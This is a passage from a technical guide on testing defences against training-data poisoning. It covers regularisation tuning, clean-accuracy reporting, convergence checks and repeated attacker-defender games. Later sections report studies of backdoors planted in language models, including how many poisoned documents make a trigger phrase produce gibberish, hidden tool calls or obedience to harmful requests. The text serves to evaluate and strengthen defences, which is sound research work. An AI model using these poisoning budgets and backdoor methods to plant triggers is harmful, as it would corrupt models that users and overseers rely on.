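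The experiments used three two-class problems: the handwritten digits 0 and 8, trousers and pullovers from Fashion-MNIST, and aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. Each had 5,000 training points and a trusted set of 500 points, or 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The attacker replaced up to 1,750 (35%) of the training points in batches of 350. For the digits and clothes, each batch required optimising 274,400 pixel values at once. The models were logistic regression and neural networks with about 25,000 or 199,000 parameters. Every result is an average over ten random splits of the data.

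Test error rose steeply under attack when there was no regularisation and, for logistic regression, also when the penalty's strength was tuned on clean data. A very strong fixed penalty limited the rise under attack but increased the error on clean data. The retuned penalty did about as well as no regularisation when there was no poison, and nearly as well as the very strong penalty when there was a lot of poison. Its strength rose with the amount of poison and then levelled off. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues show the errors only in graphs, so the size of the gain is hard to state, but the pattern was similar across data sets and for two kinds of penalty.

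Keeping settings fixed as the level of poisoning changes makes ordinary training look more fragile than it is, and so makes any defence compared with it look better. The FLORAL comparison on Moon has this problem, because the ordinary SVM kept its cap $C$ at 10 while FLORAL's settings varied with the level of poisoning. A lower $C$ means stronger regularisation, so retuning $C$ on a few trusted points might close part of the gap. Any trusted data given to one method should also be given to the others.

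More trusted data doesn't always help, because an informed attacker uses it too. When regularisation was retuned, a smaller trusted validation set gave lower test error on the digit and clothing datasets but higher error on CIFAR-10.

### Record clean accuracy

A defence can resist poison by learning very little from any of its data. Reporting accuracy without an attack exposes this. Geiping and colleagues compared several defences against Bullseye Polytope when the attacker altered 1% of the images and the defender retrained only the last layer:

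| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% | 8 |
| Filter: activation clustering | 0% | 91.3% | 7 |
| Filter: spectral signatures | 0% | 92.1% | 9 |
| Training against evasion | 5% | 77.8% | 42 |
| Training against poison, $s = 0.25$ | 90% | 91.2% | 31 |
| Training against poison, $s = 0.5$ | 70% | 89.8% | 35 |
| Training against poison, $s = 0.75$ | 10% | 88.6% | 40 |

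Training against evasion stopped nearly every attack but lowered clean accuracy by 14 points, whereas training against poison lowered it by only 3.3 points at the one setting that gave strong protection.

Both filters stopped every attack here and were faster and more accurate than the paper's defence, which the paper describes as matching them. This setting favours filters, since the poisoned images cluster around the target and the filters were given the exact number of poisoned images. When Geiping and colleagues trained the whole network from scratch, they found that their method protected much better than filtering.

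A model with high clean accuracy can still have a backdoor. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors succeeded at least 96.7% of the time, while clean accuracy on MNIST changed by at most 1.15 percentage points. Testing for backdoors therefore requires measuring how often the attack succeeds on inputs that carry the trigger.

### Measure how far the attack is from a stationary point

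If the poison was still improving when the attack stopped, the measured damage is too low. For poison that can vary continuously, a suitable measure is how far one more projected step would move it, divided by the step size $\alpha$:

$$r = \frac{1}{\alpha} \big\| P - \text{proj}\big(P + \alpha \nabla_P F\big) \big\|$$

Here $F$ is the attacker's objective and $\nabla_P F$ is its total gradient. In the nine-value example with $\alpha = 10$, $r$ is 0.02 at $x = 0$, so the attack isn't finished. At $x = -5$ the gradient is $-0.07$, but projection returns the step to $-5$, so $r$ is zero. Someone checking only the gradient would wrongly conclude that the attack could still improve.

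Carnerero-Cano and colleagues stopped each attack after a fixed 120 to 180 updates. A fixed limit doesn't show whether the poison has settled, so a tester who uses one should also report $r$. A small $r$ doesn't prove that the attack is strong, because $r$ is also zero at $x = 2$, the least harmful position. This is another reason to use several starts.

Flipped labels have no gradient, so the tester can restore one flipped label, flip another, retrain, and see whether the damage rises. If many random swaps increase the damage, the attack was far from even a local optimum. The trained defence needs a separate check, such as the fixed-point test described earlier for FLORAL.

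### When attacker and defender meet many times

These checks assume that the attacker poisons one data set. A spam filter that retrains every week faces the same attackers repeatedly, and Fu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks*, study such a case. In each round the defender trims the data by removing extreme values, and the attacker decides how extreme to make the poison. The following numbers fit their assumptions:

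| | Mild poison | Extreme poison |
|---|---|---|
| Loose trimming | defender loses 3, attacker gains 2 | defender loses 11, attacker gains 10 |
| Strict trimming | defender loses 5, attacker gains 0 | defender loses 5, attacker gains 0 |

In a single round, the attacker would respond to loose trimming with extreme poison, so the defender trims strictly and loses 5. Both sides would prefer loose trimming with mild poison, which becomes possible when the game is repeated because the defender can threaten to trim strictly forever after the first sign of extreme poison. Fu and colleagues call this tit-for-tat, although in the usual version a player punishes only the opponent's previous move.

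The threat works if the attacker cares enough about later rounds and the defender notices violations often enough. Let $g$ be the attacker's gain from extreme poison and $g - \delta$ the gain from mild poison. Let $d$ be the value of the next round relative to the current one, and $p$ the chance that a violation goes unnoticed. The attacker sticks to mild poison if

$$\delta < \frac{d(1-p)}{1-dp}\, g$$

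In the example, $g$ is 10 and $\delta$ is 8. If $d$ is 0.9, the threat of permanent punishment works only while the defender misses fewer than about 56% of violations. The formula ignores false alarms, but with noisy data a false alarm will eventually trigger the punishment. Fu and colleagues therefore propose an "elastic" rule that tightens or loosens the trimming in each round according to where the poison was in the previous round.

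Their simulated attacker follows a fixed rule too. With their stronger response setting, the poison settles 4.3 percentiles below the defender's base threshold under these two rules. An attacker who knew the defender's rule could instead place the poison just inside the current threshold in every round. The threshold would then settle only 1 percentile below its base, so the surviving poison would be more extreme than in the published test.

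The measured gains are also small. With an attack ratio of 0.4, an SVM reached 95.5% accuracy without trimming and 95.6% to 96.1% with the new strategies, compared with 96.8% on clean data. Fu and colleagues also report that an attacker who follows the equilibrium gains more than one who doesn't. Yet under tit-for-tat, poison made up 18.2% of the remaining data for the equilibrium attacker and 22.7% for the greediest one. The equilibrium attacker's points were more extreme, so we can't tell from these shares which attacker did more harm.

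For repeated training, a test should add up the damage over all rounds, including damage from poison that the defender tolerates. It should also include an attacker who behaves well until the defence relaxes.

### Count poisoned examples as well as percentages

Most of the poisoning budgets so far have been percentages of the training set. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, show that a percentage can be the wrong unit for backdoors in language models. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

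The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The same percentage of poisoned data can therefore be a much weaker attack on a small model than on a large one. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a budget of 0.001% allows about 70 documents for the smallest model, probably too few for the backdoor to work. For the largest model it allows about 1,550, six times as many as the attack needs. A defence could pass at 0.001% on the small model only because the attack was too small to work, and then fail at the same percentage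 on the large one.

Some attacks need more than 250 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls in a four-billion-parameter model. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The count again mattered more than the share. Anthropic, which took part in the 2025 study, limits that study's finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, and they didn't test whether backdoors survive realistic safety training. A tester should therefore measure an attack's success after all training is finished.

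For attacks on overall accuracy, such as those FLORAL resists, the share of the data that is poisoned still matters. In the earlier example with ten poisoned values among 100, the poison moved the estimated mean by up to 0.5. Among 1,000 values, the same ten would move it by up to 0.05.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measures this kind of damage in language models. It finds that the relative rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts clean text, is roughly $C\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share. It also proves that $a$ is normally 2 when the training loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum. In the example of the mean, doubling the share from 10% to 20% does quadruple the rise in clean loss, from 0.125 to 0.5. But the exponents measured in language models were not whole numbers, and both $C$ and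 $a$ changed with model size and training time. So even for overall damage, a result at 3% poison on a small model doesn't carry over directly to 3% on a large one.

A test report should give the number of poisoned examples, their share of the data, and the sizes of the model and training set. For backdoors, the tester should keep the number of poisoned examples fixed while adding clean data, then raise that number until the attack works or the number exceeds what a real attacker could plausibly supply.
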